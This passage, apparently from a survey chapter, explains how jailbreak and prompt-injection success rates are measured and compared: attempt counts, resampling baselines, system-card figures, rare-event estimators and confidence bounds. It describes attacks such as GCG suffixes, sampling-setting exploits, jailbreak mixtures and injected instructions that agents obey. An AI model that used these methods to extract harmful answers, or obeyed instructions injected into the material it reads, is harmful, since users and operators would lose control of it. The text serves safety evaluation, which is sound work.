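These results imply that two success rates are comparable only if the attacks were allowed the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one prominent comparison did not meet this condition. In that comparison, Huang and colleagues reported that their method, generation exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for the suffix attack GCG.

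Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. For each request, Huang and colleagues sampled 8 answers under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge assessed it. For GCG, they optimised a suffix over 500 steps, then sampled one answer. The 89% for generation exploitation is therefore close to an ASR@392, while the 31% for GCG is an ASR@1. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

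The success rate over 392 attempts can't be calculated from the 31% alone, because it also depends on how difficulty varies between requests. Under a Beta distribution with a mean of 31% and an α of 0.4, 392 independent attempts would break 92% of the requests, slightly more than generation exploitation did. With the α of 0.16 that Feng and colleagues found for ADV-LLM, they would break only 74%, so we can't tell from the published figures which attack is better.

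Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well, by testing that many of the 500 suffixes it produces as it runs. This would make the two measurements comparable, but GCG would still need access to the model's internals and a great deal of computation for each suffix, while generation exploitation only has to sample answers. Comparing their efficiency would require fixing the amount of computation instead of the number of attempts.

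Union Coverage needs the same care because it also counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, though its attempts are spread over different attack settings.

### Plain resampling as a baseline

An attack that gets many attempts should at least do better than asking the unaltered question the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this for a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues. That comparison used about 50 attempts per request for each method, but only one answer per request for the baseline without a jailbreak.

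Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 answers to each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. On the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. Repeatedly sampling answers to unaltered requests thus appears to work better than many elaborate jailbreaks.

The comparison isn't exact, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, although they expect the two judges to agree in most cases. Also, many of the 160 requests are harmless, so the 83% is weak evidence of how often Llama 2 would help with something dangerous. This flaw affects both the baseline and the jailbreaks, and the baseline still shows that the jailbreaks' success rates are due in large part to the number of attempts.

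Resampling is a weaker attack on some other models. Hughes and colleagues compared it with their altered prompts, using 500 attempts per request and a temperature of 1.

| Model | Altered prompts | Improvement over resampling | Implied rate for resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 3.5 times | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 22 times | 2.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | 3.5 times | 7% |

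Random changes to the prompt clearly helped here, but how much they helped varied widely between models. A tester therefore has to measure the baseline on each target, with the same requests, judge and number of attempts. For a harder baseline, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend Best-of-N itself, which is almost as simple as resampling.

### Repeated attempts in developers' system cards

In a system card, a developer describes the tests it ran on a new model. Anthropic's cards report success over repeated attempts for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material such as a web page or an email, hoping that an AI agent will read and obey them. The base request in this case is the action the attacker wants the agent to take.

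In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had been equally hard, the success rate would have risen to 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The rates at ten and 100 attempts therefore can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone.

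A simple model does not fit all of these figures. The Beta distribution that matches the first two predicts an attack success rate of about 85% at 100 attempts, well above the 63% that Gray Swan measured. This may be because some of the cases were practically unbreakable by these attacks, as in the version of the law with a share π of blocked requests.

Later system cards use different tests and different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports the February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 8*, an online summary, gives the figures for Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The Japanese site TechFeed gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

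| Model | Test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Indirect prompt injection | about 0.1% | 4.8% at 100 (6.1% with extended thinking) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark with 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
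| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark with 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |

The last two rows can be compared because both models faced the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. Opus 5 did better both with one attempt and with 15. Anthropic's July 2026 card for the model likewise lists prompt injection among the areas where it improved most over Opus 4.8.

The comparison at 100 attempts is less certain. If the attempts are independent and equally promising, each additional one adds no more to ASR@N than the one before. A straight line through the figures for 1 and 15 attempts therefore gives an upper limit for any number of attempts above 15. At 100 attempts, the rate for Opus 5 could be anywhere between 2% and about 13%, and the rate for Opus 4.8 between 5.5% and about 36%. The published figures make it likely that Opus 5 would still have the lower rate, but they don't guarantee it,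 because the ranges overlap.

Comparisons between other rows are even weaker. The 2.0% for Opus 5 at 15 attempts does not show that it is more robust than Mythos Preview, which had 4.8% at 100 attempts, because the number of attempts and possibly the attacks differ. According to TechFeed, Anthropic dropped its older benchmark because Claude models had come close to a perfect score on it. That is a good reason to change a test, but it means newer results can't be compared directly with older ones.

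Even figures for the same model can conflict. The summary of the Mythos Preview card reports that attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded in 1 of 148 test environments, or 0.68%. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, in the later card for Opus 4.8, 5.9% of individual attempts against Mythos Preview succeeded. In a single test with the same number of attempts in each environment, the share of environments with at least one success can't be lower than the share of successful attempts, so the attacks or the settings must have changed between the two cards.

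Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. In the same browser test, adding Anthropic's safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, they only reduced the success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A reader comparing two cards has to check whether both figures include safeguards.

Results from different developers are the hardest to compare. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score (higher is better) against known attacks on the model's connections to other services. Subtracting that score from 100% would give a failure rate, but every rate in Anthropic's cards is for different attacks on a different kind of system.

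## Estimating success probabilities too small to sample

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million. A tester who sends it 5,000 prompts has a 99.5% chance of seeing no harmful answers. Yet if people send the model a billion queries a day, it will give about 1,000 harmful answers daily. Forecasting methods such as SABER do not solve this problem, because they extrapolate from harmful answers that the tester has already seen.

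A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because the inputs that can cause it do so in only a tiny share of sampled answers. Researchers have mostly studied these two cases separately.

### A rare token from random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare inputs and called the task low probability estimation. The tester has a model *M*, an input distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that a program can sample, and a yes-or-no test *C* of the output. The aim is to estimate

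$$P_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl(C(M(x))=1\bigr)$$

when this probability is too small for successes to appear in an affordable sample. Webb and colleagues estimated the same quantity for images.

Wu and Hilton chose a setting in which the input distribution and the test for success are both defined exactly. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest logit. An input succeeds if that token is a particular target *t*. The inputs are about 20 to 35 tokens long, and a program draws most of their tokens independently. One of the eight distributions produces English words in proportion to their frequency, and another produces fragments of Python code that begin with "if". These inputs don't resemble real prompts, but a program can calculate the exact probability of each one.

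The models were transformers with only one, two or four layers. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. If a token's probability is $10^{-7}$, 65,000 random inputs have less than a 1% chance of producing it even once.

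### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution *g*, under which the target token is more common, and corrects for this by weighting each success:

$$P_{x\sim p}\bigl(M(x)=t\bigr)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}\left[\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{M(x)=t\}\right].$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* under the original distribution. Suppose the model outputs *t* exactly when the input ends with a certain pair of tokens, which happens once in 10 million inputs. The tester could make this pair appear in a tenth of the sampled inputs and leave everything else unchanged. Each success would then have a weight of $10^{-7}/0.1=10^{-6}$, and the average over all sampled inputs would be $0.1\times10^{-6}=10^{-7}$, which is the correct probability.

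The difficulty is finding a good *g*. Wu and Hilton tried two ways. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) still draws each token separately, but favours tokens that raise the target's logit:

$$g_i(x_i)\propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right).$$

The score $s_i(x_i)$ is a gradient-based estimate of how much putting token $x_i$ at position *i* changes the target's logit on average. The constant *T* sets how strongly the method favours high-scoring tokens. Because the scores and *g* depend on each other, the method updates them in turn over 256 batches of inputs.

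ITGIS cannot represent combinations, such as a target that becomes likely only when two input tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole input by the target's logit $M_t(x)$:

$$g(x)\propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right).$$

No program can sample directly from this distribution, so MHIS uses a random walk that replaces one token at a time. It uses gradients to suggest replacements, an idea Wu and Hilton took from the suffix attack GCG. They point out that any method of searching for attacks can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the weights. But if the search finds no input that works, the estimate is zero.

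### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton also wanted methods that work when the search fails. These methods use the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to extrapolate from ordinary inputs to rare ones.

The simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each random input and treats this difference as normally distributed. If the difference averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, it has to fall five standard deviations below its average for the target to have the highest logit, which has a probability of about $3\times10^{-7}$. In their tests, Wu and Hilton used a variant of this formula with constants fitted to the data.

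Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes better use of the sample. It takes the vector of activations from just before the model computes its logits, and rescales it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a step called whitening. It splits each whitened vector into a part *a* along one chosen direction and a remainder *b*. It then combines every *a* with every *b*, including those from different inputs:

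$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{(i,j): a^{(i)}+b^{(j)}\in S\bigr\}\Bigr|,$$

where *S* is the set of activations for which *t* has the highest logit. This turns 65,000 inputs into more than four billion artificial combinations, and sorting lets a program count the successes quickly.

Suppose *t* wins only when *a* and *b* both have unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. If the two are independent, the true probability is $10^{-8}$. In a sample of 65,000, six or seven inputs have the unusual *a* and about as many have the unusual *b*, but almost certainly none has both. About 43 of the artificial combinations have both. The method doesn't help if only *a* matters, and its estimate is biased if *a* and *b* are not independent. Whitening removes correlation, but other kinds of dependence can remain.

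### Which estimator won

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability *p* by the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so errors on very rare tokens count as much as errors on more common ones. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4. The table shows averages over the eight distributions. "Best constant" means giving the same estimate for every token, and random sampling does about as well here.

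| Model | Best constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best on all three models. MHIS did better than ITGIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those models. Even so, a loss of 1.48 is equivalent to always overestimating the probability by a factor of about 11.

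The scores also depend on an adjustment to the estimates. The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton replaced every estimate $x$ with $ax^c+b$. They fitted the constants to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester of a real model would not know.

Wu and Hilton remain more interested in activation methods, despite the results. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random would immediately give the right probability. They also hope that developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training on the failing inputs the search has found. An activation method might also reduce failures that no search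 can find.

### Splitting in activation space

The splitting method for images needs small moves that change the score gradually, and text has none. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, got round this by making the moves in the model's activations. Their method is called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS):

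1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, record the activations near its output, and whiten them.
2. Describe these activations by a smooth distribution π. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution for each coordinate, which resembles a normal curve but makes extreme values more likely.
3. Start from 2,000 of the recorded activations, and score each activation *u* by the target's margin over its best rival, where $z_j(u)$ is the logit of token *j*:
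$$s(u)=z_t(u)-\max_{j\ne t}z_j(u).$$
4. Set a level, update the running estimate and copy the survivors as in the image method, but keep the top 40% each time instead of the top tenth.
5. Move each copy 900 times. Each move adds random noise ξ and a small push toward typical activations,
$$u'=u+h\,\nabla\log\pi(u)+\sqrt{2h}\,\xi,$$
where *h* is the step size. Reject any move that falls below the level, and accept the others with a probability that preserves π.
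6. Repeat from step 4 until the level reaches zero, where the target token wins.

This is the most direct transfer of the image method to language models so far. The score is the same margin that Webb and colleagues used, with tokens in place of labels. Estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 rounds, or about 41 million moves, but each move requires only the last step of the model's computation.

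Sampling activations instead of images has two drawbacks. Webb and colleagues sampled from the exact distribution they had chosen, whereas GA-AMLS samples from π, which only approximates the activations that real inputs produce. The image method also produces images that cause the failure, but the activations GA-AMLS produces may not correspond to any text, so a positive estimate does not prove that any input causes the failure.

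### Scoring estimates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$

Parulekar and Liu tested the method on Wu and Hilton's models and distributions, but objected to adjusting the estimates with knowledge of the true probabilities. They introduced a loss that remains finite when an estimate is zero, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss:

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The exponent α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5 the penalties are about equal, roughly 3.0 for a tenfold error in either direction. At α = 2, with ε = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's loss, which penalizes underestimates more. The small constant ε keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite but very large. With the values Parulekar and Liu chose, the penalty for estimating zero when a token's probability is $10^{-7}$ is about 330 at α = 1.5 and about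 300,000 at α = 2.

| Penalty | Model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal (α = 1.5) | 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| | 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| | 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47.0 | 27.6 |
| Heavier for underestimates (α = 2) | 1 layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| | 2 layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| | 4 layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

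Under the new loss, the importance samplers, which won Wu and Hilton's comparison, come last. They often found no successful input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's adjustment raised those zeros to plausible values, but the new loss penalizes them heavily. The new scoring is closer to a real test, because a tester who gets a zero has no true probabilities to correct it with. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the QLD program, which improved QLD's results.

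When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates are roughly equal, GA-AMLS clearly beats QLD on two models and nearly ties on the third. On that third model, one distribution, random hexadecimal strings, accounts for two thirds of GA-AMLS's total loss. When underestimates are penalized more heavily, QLD wins because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu therefore advise choosing the estimator to fit the use. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures, for example, might accept false alarms to avoid missing a real one.

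The losses are still large in absolute terms. All the true probabilities lie between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. A tester who knew only this range and always answered $10^{-7}$ would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100, and would lose at most 16.2 per token with equal penalties. Every average loss in the upper half of the table is higher than that. GA-AMLS is often close to the true probability, but some of its estimates are far too low, which greatly raises its average loss.

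The choice of π seems to cause many of the worst errors. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. The count rose from one of the 12 (8%) to 11 (92%) when they replaced their usual Student-t distribution with a normal distribution. The random walks appeared to mix well. If π describes extreme activations poorly, the estimate can therefore be badly wrong even when the sampling works, and a tester who doesn't know the true probabilities would have trouble noticing.

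The true probabilities are uncertain too. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured rate has a standard error of about half its value. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently with equal penalties. It still beat QLD when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining tokens. GA-AMLS also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token.

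None of these experiments involves a jailbreak. The models have at most four layers, and each outputs a single token, chosen without randomness. The inputs are mostly independent tokens, whereas the words of a role-play attack depend heavily on each other. A long answer would also need a new score, because the margin at one position is weak evidence of whether the whole answer will be harmful.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

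*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful free-form answer to a fixed prompt. This is the elicitation probability, and all the randomness comes from sampling the answer.

They first showed that such answers exist. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to several models trained to refuse them. For each request, they sampled one answer at temperature 0, then 10,000 at temperature 1.

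| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature zero | Requests with at least one in 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided what was harmful, so false positives that accumulated over the 10,000 answers may explain part of the increase.

To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the answers. They make an unsafe version of the model by steering, which means adding a vector to its activations that makes refusals less likely. They sample *k* answers $y_i$ to the prompt *x* from this version and weight them by how likely the original model was to write them:

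$$\hat q=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i\mid x)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i\mid x)}\,J(y_i),$$

where *J* is again the judge's verdict. The weight is a product over all the tokens in the answer, so small differences accumulate. If the original model gave each of 200 tokens 95% of the probability that the unsafe one did, the weight would be about 0.00004. Angell and colleagues keep the weights manageable by blending the two models' probabilities, or by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. A search on a tenth of the requests picks the settings.

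The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$. The method also gave much smaller estimates, down to $5\times10^{-12}$ for one request, but these are too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples.

Judge errors can distort the smallest estimates most. The original model is more likely than the unsafe one to write a refusal, so a refusal has a weight above 1, while a harmful answer may have a tiny weight. If the true probability is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags a single refusal among 1,000 samples, the estimate will be at least one in 1,000, so a person should read the flagged answers with the largest weights. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

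Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a random walk over whole texts instead. Their program cuts an answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a graded score. They tested it on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that are unusually hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens, the walk reached stories orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling reached with the same number of tokens. The method needs only the model's answers, not its internals, but the score must rise gradually, as readability does. They note that a property that is almost always zero needs a smoother substitute. This applies to a judge's yes-or-no verdict on a refused request.

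Even a perfect estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would comply from about one in a million to 19%. Testers therefore need to know how elicitation probabilities vary across prompts, and especially how high the highest ones are.

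### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt in a small test elicits a harmful answer, then forecasts the highest such probability in a much larger set of prompts. Unlike SABER, this method can produce a forecast even if every sampled answer in the test was harmless, provided the tester can calculate the small probabilities of harmful answers.

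They convert each elicitation probability *q* into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln q),$$

which rises with *q* and spreads out the small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls along a straight line:

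$$\ln P(\psi_i>\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. They then set the left side to $\ln(1/n)$ to find the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, and use that score as the forecast for the worst of *n* prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% have at least $10^{-4}$. With a line through these two points, the forecast runs as follows:

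| Share of prompts | −ln *q* | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 13.8 | −2.63 | $10^{-6}$ (measured) |
| Top 0.1% | 9.21 | −2.22 | $10^{-4}$ (measured) |
| Top 0.01% | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| Top 0.001% | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |

The score rises by 0.41 at each step, which multiplies −ln *q* by two thirds. The worst of 100,000 prompts would be expected to produce the unwanted behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although no prompt in the test did so more than about 0.01% of the time.

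The forecast is sensitive to the few points it is fitted to. If the top-0.1% value had been $3\times10^{-5}$, the final forecast would have been 0.27%, and if it had been $3\times10^{-4}$, the forecast would have been 6.1%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts. The main tests used two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, which had not been trained to act as assistants. They saved computation by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which a program can calculate without sampling answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

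The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fits a normal curve to all the scores. But their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the baseline, a factor of about 250. Many of the forecasts that weren't within a factor of ten must therefore have missed by far more than a factor of 100. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. For the worst of 10,000 prompts, the average error fell from 2.15 powers of ten with 100 test prompts to 1.29 with 1,000.

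They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one unwanted answer when the model answers each of *n* prompts once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i).$$

This can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. These forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

Angell and colleagues criticise the use of a fixed sentence because a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test that partly addresses this. They sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term for the substance. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. But these probabilities were large enough to measure by sampling, and a key term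 can also appear in a harmless answer.

Importance sampling could supply better elicitation probabilities for such forecasts. Angell and colleagues tried this with their 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30% of them to estimate the share *F*(τ) with an elicitation probability of at most τ. The chance that the worst of *n* new prompts exceeds τ is then

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

The forecasts closely matched the results for the other 70%. But Angell and colleagues split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can forecast the effect of new wordings, but not whether it can do the same for new requests.

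Jones and colleagues make a stronger assumption about attackers. They draw the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution, and assume that attackers do not change their prompts in response to the model's answers. A real attacker who gets a partly useful answer will probably try similar prompts next. The most effective of the next 1,000 prompts could then have a far higher chance of succeeding than a line fitted to random prompts would predict.

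## Putting a confidence bound on the probability of failure

Estimates of very small success probabilities can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a tester who doesn't know the true value may not notice. A confidence bound is usually much less precise, but the tester knows how often the method gives a wrong bound. The method requires an attack distribution that a program can sample independently, and a judge whose verdicts the tester is willing to treat as correct.

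### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Suppose *k* of *n* independent attempts succeed. Clopper and Pearson published a standard way to bound the true success probability in 1934. For a confidence level of 1 − δ, the lower bound $p_L$ and the upper bound $p_U$ solve

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=\frac{\delta}{2},\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

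At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The lower bound $p_L$ is the true probability at which *k* or more successes would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the upper bound $p_U$ is the one at which *k* or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. For 12 successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from 6.4% to 20.0%. Over many such tests, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability.

If no attempt succeeds, the lower bound is zero. A tester who needs only an upper bound can put the whole 5% on that side, which gives

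$$p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If all 1,000 attempts in a test fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.30%. (The two-sided interval would give 0.37%.) At a success probability of 0.30%, 1,000 attempts would all fail 5% of the time, so 10,000 attempts would all fail with a probability of $0.05^{10}$, or about one in 10 trillion. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts could therefore be almost certain to succeed at least once, even if a test of 1,000 attempts found no successes.

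| Attempts in the test, none successful | 95% upper bound | Chance of a success in 10,000 new attempts, if the bound is the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3% |

The tester would need about 3 million attempts without a success to bring the last figure down to 1%. The table also assumes that every new attempt draws a fresh request and a fresh attack. For an attacker who keeps trying one request, the relevant probability is that request's own success rate, which can be far above the average.

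When some attempts do succeed, the one-sided upper bound is a quantile of a Beta distribution, as Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, write it:

$$p_U=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(1-\delta;\;k+1,\;n-k).$$

One success in 1,000 attempts raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%, and ten successes raise it to 1.7%.

### Mistakes that invalidate the bound

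The formula applies only to independent attempts, and repeated attempts at a few requests are not independent draws from the whole distribution. Suppose 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. A tester who tries ten random requests 100 times each has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, and would then report an upper bound of 0.3%, although the true rate is 2%. The sample contained only ten independent requests, and ten independent attempts with no successes give an upper bound of 26%.

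Testing many candidates and reporting the best one also weakens the guarantee, because each test is another chance for a bad candidate to pass by luck. Jawad and colleagues faced this problem when searching for instructions that turn a general language model into a filter against attacks. They wanted the filter to miss less than a chosen share of attacks. In their simpler method, they write a fixed pool of candidate instructions using one dataset, test them on another, and divide the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. For a candidate that misses none of 1,000 attacks, dividing by 20 raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 0.3% to 0.6%.

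If a developer repairs a model's failures and then repeats the same test, finding no failures the second time is weak evidence about new attacks, because the repaired model depends on the test data. The simplest remedy is to draw new attacks for the final test. Jawad and colleagues' other method allows a search to learn from its test results, but it reveals only coarse information about the protected attacks and stops after using up a fixed allowance.

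The tester should also fix the number of attempts in advance. The upper bound falls steadily between successful attacks and jumps when one occurs, so a tester who watches it and stops when it has dropped far enough will report bounds that are too low.

### Certifying bias under random prefixes

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, applied the interval to distributions of prompts. They argue that some prompt will always make a language model produce a biased answer, so a useful guarantee has to concern how often this happens. They start with a pair of prompts that differ only in the gender or race of the person described. A program puts the same random prefix before both and sends each to the model separately. A detector *D* then compares the answers and returns 0 if it finds no bias. For a model *L* and a distribution Δ over such pairs, the certificate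 bounds

$$P_{(P_1,P_2)\sim\Delta}\bigl[D\bigl(L(P_1),L(P_2)\bigr)=0\bigr].$$

They built the prefixes in three ways:

- **Random tokens.** The program draws a fixed number of tokens uniformly from the vocabulary.
- **Mixtures of jailbreaks.** The program keeps every instruction of one well-known jailbreak, inserts instructions from others between them with a set probability and in random order, and then replaces a few tokens at random.
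- **Noisy jailbreaks.** The program converts the main jailbreak into the model's input vectors and adds uniform noise. This requires access to the model's internals.

For each pair of prompts and type of prefix, they drew 50 prefixes and calculated a 95% interval. A certificate took one to two minutes. The table shows results for gender bias, averaged over 250 pairs about people's occupations. The last two columns give the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of unbiased answers.

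| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Unbiased with the main jailbreak | Random tokens | Mixtures of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

GPT-4 gave almost no biased answers with the unaltered jailbreak, but it gave enough of them with the mixtures to lower the average upper bound to 96%. Testing only the original jailbreak would not have revealed this higher rate of bias.

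If the detector finds no bias in any of 50 draws, the interval is 93–100%, which is the best possible result. A model that is biased 7% of the time could still get this result by luck, and someone who tried 50 more prefixes on it would almost certainly get a biased answer. So the certificates can expose a bad model with few draws, but 50 draws are far too few to establish that bias is rare.

The averages are not 95% intervals. Each of the 250 certificates has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so as many as 12 or 13 could be expected to miss the true value. The ranges in the table are wide because they reflect uncertainty about individual pairs. An interval for the average over all pairs could be much narrower, because it would use 12,500 draws.

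### Writing the distribution as a program

Chaudhary also led the work on *Lumos* (with Jain and colleagues, 2025), a programming language for such tests. Earlier certificates came from separate scripts, which were hard to adapt and made it easy for a programmer to break the independence of the draws. A Lumos user instead writes the whole distribution as a short program. The first line sets the confidence level, the number of draws and the type of interval. The next lines describe one random draw, and the last passes the judge's verdict to the part of Lumos that calculates the bounds.

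The program draws from a graph, a set of items with links between related ones. In a test of conversations, for instance, the items are harmful questions and the links join questions with similar meanings. The program works as follows:

1. Pick a first question at random, using weights that the tester chooses.
2. Pick a second question from those linked to the first, and a third from those linked to the second, without repeating any.
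3. Put the questions to the model in order, including the earlier exchanges each time.
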